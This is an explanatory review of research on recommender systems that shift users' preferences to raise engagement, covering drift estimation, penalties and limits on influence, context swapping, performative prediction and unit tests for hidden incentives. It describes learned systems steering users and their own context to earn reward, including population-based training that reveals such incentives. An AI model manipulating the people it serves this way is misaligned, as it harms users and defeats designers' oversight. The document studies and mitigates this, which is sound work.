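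Their tastes changed according to a rule from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step a user tended to move towards preferences she expected the site to satisfy, but she gave her existing preferences a weight of 0.9. She also expected future slates to exaggerate the mix in the current one. If a slate was 60 percent one type and 40 percent another, she expected future slates to be about 77 and 23 percent. The estimating network received the slates, the picks and the correct choice model, but none of these rules.

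The data consisted of 10,000 histories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 held out for testing. At each step of a held-out history, the network predicted the user's preferences and choice from the earlier steps. Carroll and colleagues compared these predictions with exact inference in a hidden Markov model, which describes a system whose state can be observed only through its effects. This model had the true rules of preference change, so its predictions were the best possible from the same clicks. The network did about as well, which is encouraging because it had to learn the drift from clicks alone. However, real readers' preferences are unlikely to drift so regularly, and the network is unlikely to have a choice model known to be right.

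In a second test, they asked whether the network could predict how a whole population's preferences would drift under the random recommender. They simulated 1,000 histories with no past clicks to start from and averaged the predicted preferences. They plotted the predictions next to the true preferences of 1,000 users who had interacted with the random recommender, and the two showed a similar drift. They report no numerical error for this comparison, and because it concerns the average, it doesn't establish that the forecast was right for any particular user.

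The training data also made this test fairly easy. Half of the histories came from a recommender that chose at random among narrow slates, each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, the recommender showed an even mixture of all types 80 percent of the time, just as the baseline, a random recommender, does. About 40 percent of all slates in the data therefore matched the baseline's. If the draws at each step were independent, about 400 of the 7,500 training histories consisted entirely of such slates. Carroll and colleagues chose this training data to represent a site that has already used something close to its baseline. Most real sites personalise nearly everything they show, so their logs would contain far less evidence about readers who see a random selection.

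The networks' estimates of users' initial preferences were nearly as good as exact inference, but their predictions of how those preferences would have developed under the random recommender were somewhat worse than the other predictions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because any error in the estimated initial preferences carries over into the prediction, and because the network has to predict changes under a recommender that didn't produce its training data.

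### Drift rules written by hand

Before this work, researchers who simulated preference change usually wrote the rule of drift themselves, as Krueger and colleagues did for their simulated news site. Researchers at Harvard and Facebook published a more elaborate rule in 2021. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, consider a recommender that gives each item a score $z$ and predicts from it that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. They assume that the true probability is

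$$\pi = \sigma(z) + \gamma\, \alpha(z)\, r(z), \qquad r(z) = K z\, e^{-z^2}.$$

The drift function $r$ pushes the user further in the direction she already leans. The constant $K$, about 2.33, keeps $r$ between −1 and 1, the factor $\alpha$ keeps the result a valid probability, and $\gamma$ measures how easily the user is swayed. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, if the recommender predicts a 67 percent chance that a user will like an item, the actual chance is 83 percent. If it predicts 33 percent, the actual chance is 17 percent. The chance changes little for a user with a firm taste, from 88.1 to 88.6 percent.

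Because users respond more strongly than predicted, the recommender keeps revising its estimate of their preferences towards the extremes. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the items, this estimate never settles unless it starts out completely neutral. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, explains that even a slight initial preference for a category can therefore lead to ever more recommendations from it.

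The proof assumes that people always reinforce their leanings, so it can't establish that they do. Simulations with real film and music ratings don't test this assumption either, because the ratings supplied only the items and the users' starting tastes, while the rule for how tastes drift stayed the same. Facebook also ran a three-week trial with 37,000 users in each of two groups, in which it demoted videos with borderline nudity for people who had been seeing many of them. The treated group saw fewer such videos and interacted with content up to 2 percent more. Demotion would reduce views whether or not tastes drift, so the trial tested the remedy but not the drift rule.

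The choice of rule can determine what counts as natural drift. The proof by Kalimeris and colleagues requires only that every item have some chance of appearing, so it also covers a recommender that shows items at random. Under their rule, the natural preference shift therefore steadily amplifies the user's initial leanings. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) instead assumes that each person has an innate opinion. In its simulations, a user who keeps consuming opposing content drifts away from that opinion, but one who consumes less and less returns to it. The parameter values were chosen to illustrate this clearly, although other values gave the same pattern. Choosing between the two rules would require data about real people.

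Some researchers simulate users with a language model instead of writing a drift equation. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a site that recommended only action and horror films, then rated 500 randomly chosen films. After more than 20 pages of browsing, they tended to give higher ratings to the genres they had seen most. This matches the exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like what they encounter often. But the language model may have learned about that effect from its training texts, so the match is weak evidence of how fast or how far real viewers' preferences drift. The researchers call for validation on other data.

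### Learning changing tastes from real logs

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large-scale counterpart to Carroll and colleagues' method. It fits a choice model to the Netflix viewing of two million users in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. A network similar to a transformer summarises a user's current preferences from the titles she has watched, and the choice model then predicts which title, if any, she will watch that day. The model adds a bonus to the value of each recommended title to separate the recommendation's effect from the user's own taste. It also lets users watch nothing, which is more realistic than Carroll and colleagues' simulation, in which every user had to pick something from every slate.

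Netflix checked part of this model against an experiment. It randomly varied how prominently different categories of titles appeared to different users and measured how viewing moved from some titles to others. The model's predictions of these movements correlated with the experimental results at 0.86. Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to simulate other recommenders. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 percent, recommendations of the most popular titles by 12 percent, and the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier by 4 percent.

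These figures measure engagement, not how far a year of random recommendations would change what people like. The experiment tested how users substitute one title for another. A model could predict those substitutions well and still be wrong about how tastes develop.

Interpreting such a model also raises an old problem, which Zielnicki and colleagues trace to the economist James Heckman. Suppose a viewer watches three crime dramas in a row. The first may have given her a taste for the others, or she may have liked crime dramas all along. Either way, a network that takes her viewing history as input will raise its estimate of her interest in crime dramas after each one and predict her next choice well. But the two explanations imply different baselines. If the first drama created the taste, she would have had other interests had the recommender never shown it, whereas if she already liked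 crime dramas, removing it would have changed only what she watched. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations.

Random variation in what people see can help separate them. If users who happened to receive a random crime drama went on to choose more crime than similar users who did not, the drama would be the likely cause. Logs like those Zhang and colleagues examined contain random items, but only as occasional insertions in an otherwise personalised feed. These insertions could show how one unexpected video affects a user's next choices. A natural preference shift involves months in which every item is random, so estimating it from single insertions would require a further assumption about how their effects add up.

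## Penalising departures from the baseline in simulated recommenders

Once designers have estimated how a reader's preferences would develop with a recommender and under a baseline, they can measure the gap between the two and subtract it from the recommender's score during training. Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do both in 2022 and tried it on simulated users. The penalty greatly reduced the targeted shifts, but it also reduced engagement more than their wording suggests, and their measure of the gap has some odd properties.

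### Valuing the same item twice

The measure starts from the items that a user picks while the recommender is running. Designers value each item twice, once under the preferences she has now and once under the preferences she would have had under the baseline, and take the difference:

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},\, u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

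Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item she picks at step $t$ from the slate the recommender $\pi$ shows her, $u_t^{\pi}$ represents her preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents her preferences under the baseline. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the picks and preferences that might occur. A large total means that she now values items she would have valued much less under the baseline.

The reader's interest in crime stories rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and would have risen to 0.52 if the site had shown her random stories. If her only other interest is science, her preferences are a pair of numbers, crime first: (0.50, 0.87) at the start, (0.80, 0.60) now, and (0.52, 0.85) under the random baseline. A pure crime story is (1, 0), a pure science story is (0, 1), and a story about forensic science is (0.71, 0.71). The forensic story is now worth 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.71 × 0.60, or 0.99, to her.

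| Story she picks | Value now | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Departure from natural preferences | Sum of the three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.82 |
| Forensic science | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.93 |
| Science | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.25 | 2.32 |

Her preferences are the same in every row, yet the departure ranges from 0.28 to −0.25 depending on what she picks. This makes some sense, because a site that has given her a taste for crime will mostly show her crime stories. Four crime stories and one science story add up to a departure of 0.87, so the penalty is largest where the site benefits from the change. But if she reads only about forensic science, the departure is almost zero, even though her tastes have moved just as far. The ordinary geometric distance between her present and natural preferences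 is 0.38 whatever she reads. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could easily use a different measure.

### From a penalty to a sum of three values

In training, they subtract two departures from ordinary engagement, one measured from the user's initial preferences and the other from her natural preferences. Write $V$ for the total value of her picks under her present preferences, which is ordinary engagement, and $V_0$ and $V_{\text{nat}}$ for their total value under her initial and natural preferences. With penalty weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the objective is

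$$V - \nu_1 (V - V_0) - \nu_2 (V - V_{\text{nat}}) = (1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\,V + \nu_1 V_0 + \nu_2 V_{\text{nat}}.$$

If the two weights add up to less than 1, dividing everything by $1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2$ doesn't change which recommender is best, and the objective becomes

$$V + \nu_1' V_0 + \nu_2' V_{\text{nat}}.$$

The recommender is therefore rewarded for items that would please the user as she is, as she was, and as she would have become. Carroll and colleagues set both new weights to 1, which corresponds to original penalty weights of one third each. Much heavier penalties would make little sense with this measure, because if the original weights added up to 1, the user's present tastes would drop out of the objective, and above 1 the recommender would be rewarded for showing her things she currently dislikes.

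In the example, the crime story scores higher than the science story on ordinary engagement, 0.80 to 0.60. Summing the three values reverses the order, with 2.32 for science and 1.82 for crime. Carroll and colleagues describe the sum as a hedge against uncertainty about what a shift in preferences is worth. They think it is at least wrong to give the shift itself no positive or negative value, as ordinary engagement does.

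The paper's pseudocode adds the departure to the reward, whereas this derivation subtracts it. The pseudocode presumably contains a misprint, since adding the departure would reward the recommender for shifting people's preferences, so implementations should follow the derivation.

### A simulation in which changing tastes pays

The simulated users are the same ones Carroll and colleagues used to test their estimates. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and these directions start around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the user's direction and the item's, so it is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

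A recommender can increase engagement by influencing users' preferences because users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. The consistency parameter $\beta$ in the choice model has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Under this model, if a slate contained an even mixture of everything, a user at 80 degrees would pick items worth 0.45 to her on average, while a user at 270 degrees would pick items worth 0.86. The recommender can thus nearly double its engagement by moving users from the first region to the second, without getting any better at choosing items.

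The higher-reward region is far from where users start. An item that perfectly suits a user at 270 degrees would have been worth −0.77 to the same user at 130 degrees, and would be worth −0.98 to a user whose tastes had settled at 80 degrees. The unpenalised recommenders still drove users towards 270 degrees, whereas users who saw random items drifted towards 80. Directions on a circle have no moral meaning, but Carroll and colleagues illustrate such shifts in their conference slides with a scale from sensationalised news to dry journalism.

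The researchers trained four recommenders, each of which chose among six slates concentrated on different directions. Two were myopic, and the other two had a long horizon and weighted each step 0.99 times as much as the one before. One recommender of each kind trained on engagement alone and the other on the sum of the three values. In this first experiment, the recommenders trained by interacting directly with the simulated users, and the researchers calculated the baselines from the true rules of preference change, so errors in a learned user model could not affect the results.

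### What the penalty achieved and what it cost

The table gives totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories, with standard errors below 0.1. The two departures follow from the other rows by subtraction. Rounding makes the summed scores differ from the sums of the rows by up to 0.02.

| | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
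| Engagement (value under present preferences) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Summed score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| Departure from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| Departure from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

The best evidence for the measure is in the first two columns, because neither of those recommenders trained on the baseline values. The long-horizon recommender earned 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, yet the items its users picked would have had negative total value to them by either their initial or their natural preferences. Anyone who looked only at engagement would have chosen this recommender, but the departures from the baseline indicate that it changed users most, which agrees with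 the plots of their actual preferences.

Penalising the long-horizon recommender raised the value of users' picks under their natural preferences from −1.09 to 4.57, and under their initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is about 30 percent and leaves engagement 8 percent below that of the unpenalised myopic recommender. A company that depends on advertising would probably not consider that slight. A lighter penalty might reduce the loss, but the table covers only one set of weights.

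Part of the rise in the summed score, from 6.33 to 16.05, is built in, because with equal weights that score is what the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise. Carroll and colleagues consider the sum a better proxy for true value than any of its parts, and they use it for their headline comparisons. On that measure, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender is 35 percent worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one is 40 percent worse than the penalised long-horizon one. The second comparison favours the penalised recommender, since it was trained to maximise the score used to judge it. A more independent test would use a standard that none of the recommenders had trained on, such as a different baseline.

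In this simulation, the penalty reduced the myopic recommender's departure from natural preferences only from 3.70 to 3.10, but reduced the long-horizon recommender's from 8.58 to 0.71. The penalty steers a myopic recommender towards items that would also have suited the user under the baselines, but only a long-horizon recommender can avoid slates that would lead to penalties later. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised myopic recommender's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary. Its engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20, which is possible because a recommender that looks only one step ahead doesn't maximise total engagement even without the penalty.

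The −0.93 in the last column shows that the measure is flawed, because a true distance is never negative and is zero only when two things coincide. Here the users picked items that would have suited their initial preferences better than their present ones, so the "penalty" became a bonus. A recommender can earn this bonus by serving people's old tastes after those tastes have changed. Negative and positive departures can also cancel when designers add them over time or average them over users, so a result near zero doesn't prove that nobody changed.

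The penalised long-horizon recommender also scored higher under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their natural ones (4.57). One would expect this if it kept users near their starting point when they would otherwise have drifted away. The term for initial preferences rewards that, and it has the same weight as the term for natural preferences. Since the researchers penalised departures from both together, their results don't show how a recommender would behave if it weren't penalised for letting users drift naturally.

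Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and that this won't happen in every real setting. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can counteract a strong incentive when designers know the baseline exactly. It can't measure how large the incentive is on a real site, or how much engagement the site would lose by removing it.

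### How heavy the penalty must be

Researchers in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time, have since asked how large a penalty must be relative to the reward for engagement. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) model users whose opinions depend on their friends, their inner beliefs and what the site recommends. The recommender is rewarded when its recommendations agree with users' opinions. It is penalised for extreme opinions, for strong recommendations, for treating neighbours in the network differently, and for any departure from the opinions users would settle on without it. Mariano and Frasca square this departure, so it can never add to the reward.

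The case of one user and one topic shows how the terms compete. Let $x$ be the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and $u$ the position that the site recommends to her. Suppose that without the recommender her opinion would settle at 0. The cost at each moment is

$$-e\,x u + (p + d)\,x^2 + r\,u^2,$$

where $e$ is the weight on engagement, $p$ the weight on extreme opinions, $d$ the weight on departures from the baseline and $r$ the weight on strong recommendations. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is $u = ex/2r$. Putting this back into the formula leaves a cost of

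$$\left(p + d - \frac{e^2}{4r}\right) x^2.$$

If the bracket is positive, the cost is lowest when the user's opinion is neutral. If it is negative, the cost keeps falling as the opinion becomes more extreme, despite the objective's two penalties against that. For a whole network, Mariano and Frasca prove that the objective is safe in this sense if the smallest $p$ plus the smallest $d$ exceeds the square of the largest $e$ divided by four times the smallest $r$. Doubling the engagement weight therefore quadruples the penalty needed. With $r$ at 1, the condition requires penalties that add up to more than 1 for an engagement weight of 2, and more than 4 for a weight of 4.

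They also construct examples, each with one user and two topics, of what can happen when the condition fails. In one, the recommendations that minimise the stated cost function let the user's opinions grow without limit. In another, no best recommendation exists. In a third, the penalties exactly offset the reward for engagement, and the opinions still diverge. Real opinions can't grow without limit, so it is better to read these examples as signs of a badly designed objective than as forecasts. A sequel, Mariano and Frasca's *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), examines such failures further.

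*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), by the same two researchers, simulates 20 users in four communities with opinions on three topics. The simulation gives engagement a weight of 0.6, extreme opinions 0.4, departures from the baseline 1 and strong recommendations 1.5. Under the rule above, the penalties on extreme opinions and departures must add up to more than 0.06, and here they total 1.4. The rule leaves out one term in the new cost function, which penalises recommendations that clash with a user's opinion. Users' opinions settle, as the rule predicts. But the penalties are so far above the minimum that the example offers little evidence about a company that wants to use the lightest penalty it can. The researchers also plot the trade-off with engagement, but they don't state how much the penalties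 reduce it.

Mariano and Frasca's baseline is also a fixed end point, whereas natural preferences in Carroll and colleagues' method change over time. If a reader's interest in crime would rise by itself from 0.50 to a final level of 0.55, the recommender is penalised in the first week because her interest is still below 0.55. It could reduce the penalty by speeding up the rise. They also assume full knowledge of every user's opinions and of who influences whom, but acknowledge that a real site would have to estimate these from sparse and noisy data.

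Designers can avoid estimating a baseline by mixing in content that differs from what users already think. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) simulate this with 100 users over 30 steps and trace how engagement and polarisation vary with the amount of such content. This diversity weakens the feedback loop between opinions and recommendations. But without a counterfactual, designers can't tell how much of the remaining change in opinions the recommender caused.

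### Limits instead of prices

A penalty puts a price on influence, and a recommender can find the price worth paying. If a shift costs it the equivalent of five clicks and brings in six, training will favour the shift. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose fixed limits that no amount of engagement can buy off. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

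$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at step $t$, and $d$ is a distance. A policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The first sets a budget $B$ for influence over the whole period, and the second caps the gap at each step. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance, the limits and the baseline to designers. They suggest, for instance, that designers might compare an educational system with a human tutor. They report no experiments, so their work doesn't show how much such limits would reduce engagement.

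The cap is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment. Suppose designers allow a total of 1.2 over five weeks and a gap of at most 0.22 in any week. One recommender gradually raises a reader's interest in crime, and the gap grows steadily from 0.05 in the first week to 0.25 in the fifth. The total is 0.75, but the recommender breaks the cap in the last week. Another opens a gap of 0.20 in the first week and keeps it there. Its total is 1.00, so it meets both conditions, although it changed the reader's interest four times as fast. To limit speed, designers would have to cap how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

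How strict a budget is depends heavily on the length of the period. A lasting gap of 0.05 would use up 1.2 in 24 weeks, so a budget that is generous for five weeks would be very strict for a year. If designers apply the limits to the average of a whole readership, they can also miss changes in individual readers. Suppose the readers' average interest in crime would be 0.55 without the recommender, and the recommender drives half of them to 0.90 and the other half to 0.20. The average is still 0.55, so the measured gap is zero. Designers would have to calculate the gap for each reader to detect the change.

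Limits and penalties can lead to the same recommender, because designers can often raise a penalty's weight until the shift falls below the level they want. The two methods differ in what designers have to decide beforehand. To set a penalty, designers need to know how much engagement a given shift is worth, and they find out the size of the shift after training. With a limit, they choose the largest acceptable shift and find out afterwards how much engagement is lost. A limit also doesn't penalise shifts below it, so if more influence brings more clicks, training will tend to push the shift up to the limit. A system can always meet Kanwal and Tran's limits by following the baseline policy, provided it can carry that policy out. A site can show random stories, for example, but a chatbot may be unable to teach as a human tutor would.

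Users can also limit their drift themselves. In the model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a person might have an innate opinion of 0.2 and use a site that always recommends 0.8. If she clicks on everything, and her innate opinion and the recommendations influence her equally, her opinion settles at 0.5. But she can choose a tolerance for drift and click less often to stay within it. With a tolerance of 0.1, her opinion ends between 0.2 and 0.3, and she can still click at a moderate rate.

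## Testing behaviour in swapped and held-fixed contexts

Penalties and limits on preference shifts depend on an estimate of what users privately want. Designers can look for influence without that estimate by swapping the contexts of an old policy and a new one. They score each policy in the context it has produced, then score it again in the other's context. If the new policy does much better than the old one only among users it has already changed, its higher score is weak evidence that it does better work.

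### Four scores and two ways to split a gain

Suppose a news site scores its recommenders on a proxy that runs from 0 to 100. The old recommender scores 60 with its own readers. The new one has served a separate group for a year and scores 80 with them. The site then tries each recommender on the other's readers.

| | Old recommender's readers | New recommender's readers |
|---|---|---|
| Old recommender | 60 | 74 |
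| New recommender | 65 | 80 |

The total gain is 20 points (80 − 60). With the old recommender's readers, the new recommender is only 5 points better (65 − 60), so the other 15 come from the change in readers (80 − 65). If the readers change first, the old recommender gains 14 points without itself improving (74 − 60), and replacing it adds the other 6 (80 − 74). The context's share is therefore 15 or 14 points, depending on which change is counted first. The one-point difference belongs to neither change alone, because it comes from the new recommender leading by 5 points with the old readers and by 6 with the new ones.

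A one-point gap hardly matters, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose a recommender turns its readers into chess fans and is good only at recommending chess. It might score 60 with ordinary readers and 80 with its chess fans, while the old recommender scores 60 with both. The context's share is then 20 points if the split starts with the old readers and zero if it starts with the new ones. The first figure is safer for a check on influence, because the recommender gets credit only for what it could have achieved among readers it had not changed. Publishing all four scores is better still.

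### Learning and steering

The same split appears in the theory of performative prediction, which concerns predictions that influence what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using a model $\theta$, and define the decoupled performative risk as

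$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta, \theta') = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta').$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of error. The model $\theta$ produces the data, and the model $\theta'$ makes predictions about them. When the two models are the same, the formula gives the model's performative risk, which is its average error in the context it creates.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review with the same main title, distinguish two ways to lower that risk. A model can predict better in current conditions, which they call learning, or move the data to where prediction is easier, which they call steering. Write $\phi$ for the old model and $\theta$ for the new one. Adding and subtracting the new model's error on the old data splits the improvement into these two parts:

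$$\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\phi) - \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\phi) - \mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\theta)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\theta) - \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The news site's scores count successes instead of errors, so the signs in the formula reverse. The formula then gives 5 points of learning and 15 points of steering. The review uses only this order. Putting $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\phi)$ in the middle instead gives the 14-point version.

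A model can have a lower overall error even though the shares it predicts are less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the best model changes when predictions affect outcomes, and the same example can be applied to two equal-sized groups of readers. The model predicts that a share $\tfrac12 + \theta$ of one group and $\tfrac12 - \theta$ of the other will click on a story. The true shares are $\tfrac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$ and $\tfrac12 - (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$, so a larger $\theta$ moves the groups further apart. Suppose $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. If the site keeps retraining the model on the clicks it produces, $\theta$ settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 0.27. The model then correctly predicts 77 and 23 percent. But the model with the lowest performative risk has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.4. It predicts 90 and 10 percent when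 the true shares are 80 and 20. The mean squared errors are as follows.

| | Retrained model's readers | Lowest-risk model's readers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.179 | 0.161 |
| Lowest-risk model | 0.197 | 0.170 |

The lowest-risk model is overconfident, and its error on the retrained model's readers is 0.018 higher. It makes up for this by pushing readers towards more predictable behaviour, which cuts its error by 0.027.

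The retrained model is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, meaning that no model of the same kind has a smaller error on the data the retrained model produces. Another model of that kind can improve the score only by steering. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never give a reason to doubt it. A site that tests its recommender only on its present readers could therefore find nothing wrong, however much the recommender had changed them.

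Designers can easily fill in the other two scores for a program that only predicts, by running the new model on old records. But a recommender also decides what readers see. The old records don't contain readers' reactions to stories that only the new recommender would have shown, so designers need live readers or a simulation.

The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the model in use, but real readers also change for other reasons. Suppose an election made everyone's clicks easier to predict, so that by the end of the year the old recommender would have scored 66 with readers it had served throughout. Of the 14 points it gained from the new recommender's readers, 6 would be due to the election and 8 to the new recommender. The comparison group should therefore be readers measured on the same date who have stayed with the baseline recommender.

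### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Swapping contexts measures how much a finished policy gained from the changes it made. Krueger and colleagues wanted to find out beforehand whether a training method would teach a system to seek such gains. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

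On the news site, an incentive to drive away readers with wide interests is present whenever their clicks are harder to predict. It may be hidden from a recommender that learns only from the current click but revealed to a procedure that selects among recommenders. Even if it is revealed, the selected recommenders might not pursue it, because the connection between today's front page and next month's readership is hard to learn. A large simulation in which recommenders don't drive these readers away is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues instead built two environments simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

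In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers in each round, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. However, if the guess for $y_2$ is above 0.5, $y_1$ will be exactly 0 in the next round. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 ($0.5^2$) to the expected squared error on $y_2$ but removes all of $y_1$'s variance from the next round. If both variances are 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has a total expected error of 2 per round. One that always guesses just over 0.5 for $y_2$ has an error of about 2.25 in the first round and 1.25 in every later one. The learner should guess 0, and it fails to the extent that it guesses above 0.5.

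In the dilemma test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. Over many rounds, a steady cooperator averages 0 and a steady defector −0.5. The designers want an agent that maximises only its current reward, so it should defect in this test. An agent that cooperates has given up current reward to improve its own future context.

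Splitting the gain with the old context first produces the same pattern in both tests. The table shows errors as negative scores.

| | Intended policy in its own context | Influencing policy in that context | Influencing policy in its own context | Learning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | −2 | −2.25 | −1.25 | −0.25 | +1 |
| Dilemma test | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the weakest learners with copies of the strongest. The same method produced the selected recommenders in the news simulation. Many of the large populations failed, although the score hadn't changed and each learner still trained only on the current round. Failures were more common with more frequent selection and larger populations. A larger population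 is more likely to contain a learner that does unusually well by influencing its context, and selection then spreads copies of it.

Some populations failed even when selection took place after every round, which leaves no time for giving up reward now to bring more reward later. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards when selection takes place.

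To test this explanation, they tried Q-learning, which involves no selection. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous action were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating, and the two estimates can stay close together. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, even though it gave no weight to future rewards. This happened only when the researchers planted a memory of a poorly rewarded defection and made the first state cooperative. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. Even so, setting a system's horizon to a single step doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if only the present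 mattered.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose preventing a learner from benefiting from a shift it has caused. They train several learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to another copy after each round. With ten learners, each returns to a given copy only after ten rounds. If selection happens before then, a learner's score includes no gains from changes it made in earlier rounds.

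In the dilemma test, an agent that cooperates loses half a point before another agent takes its place. The new agent inherits a cooperative history and earns a full point more than it otherwise would. Because selection depends on how learners rank against each other, cooperating puts the first agent at a disadvantage to a rival.

Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and under Q-learning no agent ended up mostly cooperating. Swapping was less effective in small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. This may be because, in a small group, the agent that benefits is more often a copy of the one that cooperated, so cooperating is less of a sacrifice.

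Swapping also assumes that the copies don't affect each other. This assumption would fail if a company rotated recommenders among groups of real readers and readers in different groups shared stories.

### Why swapping failed in the news simulation

The method did not work in the researchers' simulated news site, where the context changes in a more complicated way. The site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. When a reader of type $x$ visits and the recommender puts an article of type $\hat y$ at the top of the page, two quantities change:

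$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + \alpha_2.$$

The number $g_x$ is the loyalty of readers of type $x$, and $W_{x,\hat y}$ is their interest in articles of type $\hat y$. After each visit, the simulation rescales the reader type's interests so that their squares sum to 1, and a growing interest in one type of article therefore shrinks the others. The chance that the next visitor is of type $x$ is proportional to $e^{g_x}$.

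The paper sets $\alpha_1$ to 0.03, so a hundred visits with an average interest of 0.5 in the top article would raise a type's loyalty by 1.5. Readers of that type would then visit about 4.5 times as often as readers of a type whose loyalty had stayed the same. Each further visit could raise their loyalty again, which is how a single type can come to make up the whole audience. Interests change ten times more slowly, with $\alpha_2$ at 0.003. The main results held for other values as long as the audience started out evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests.

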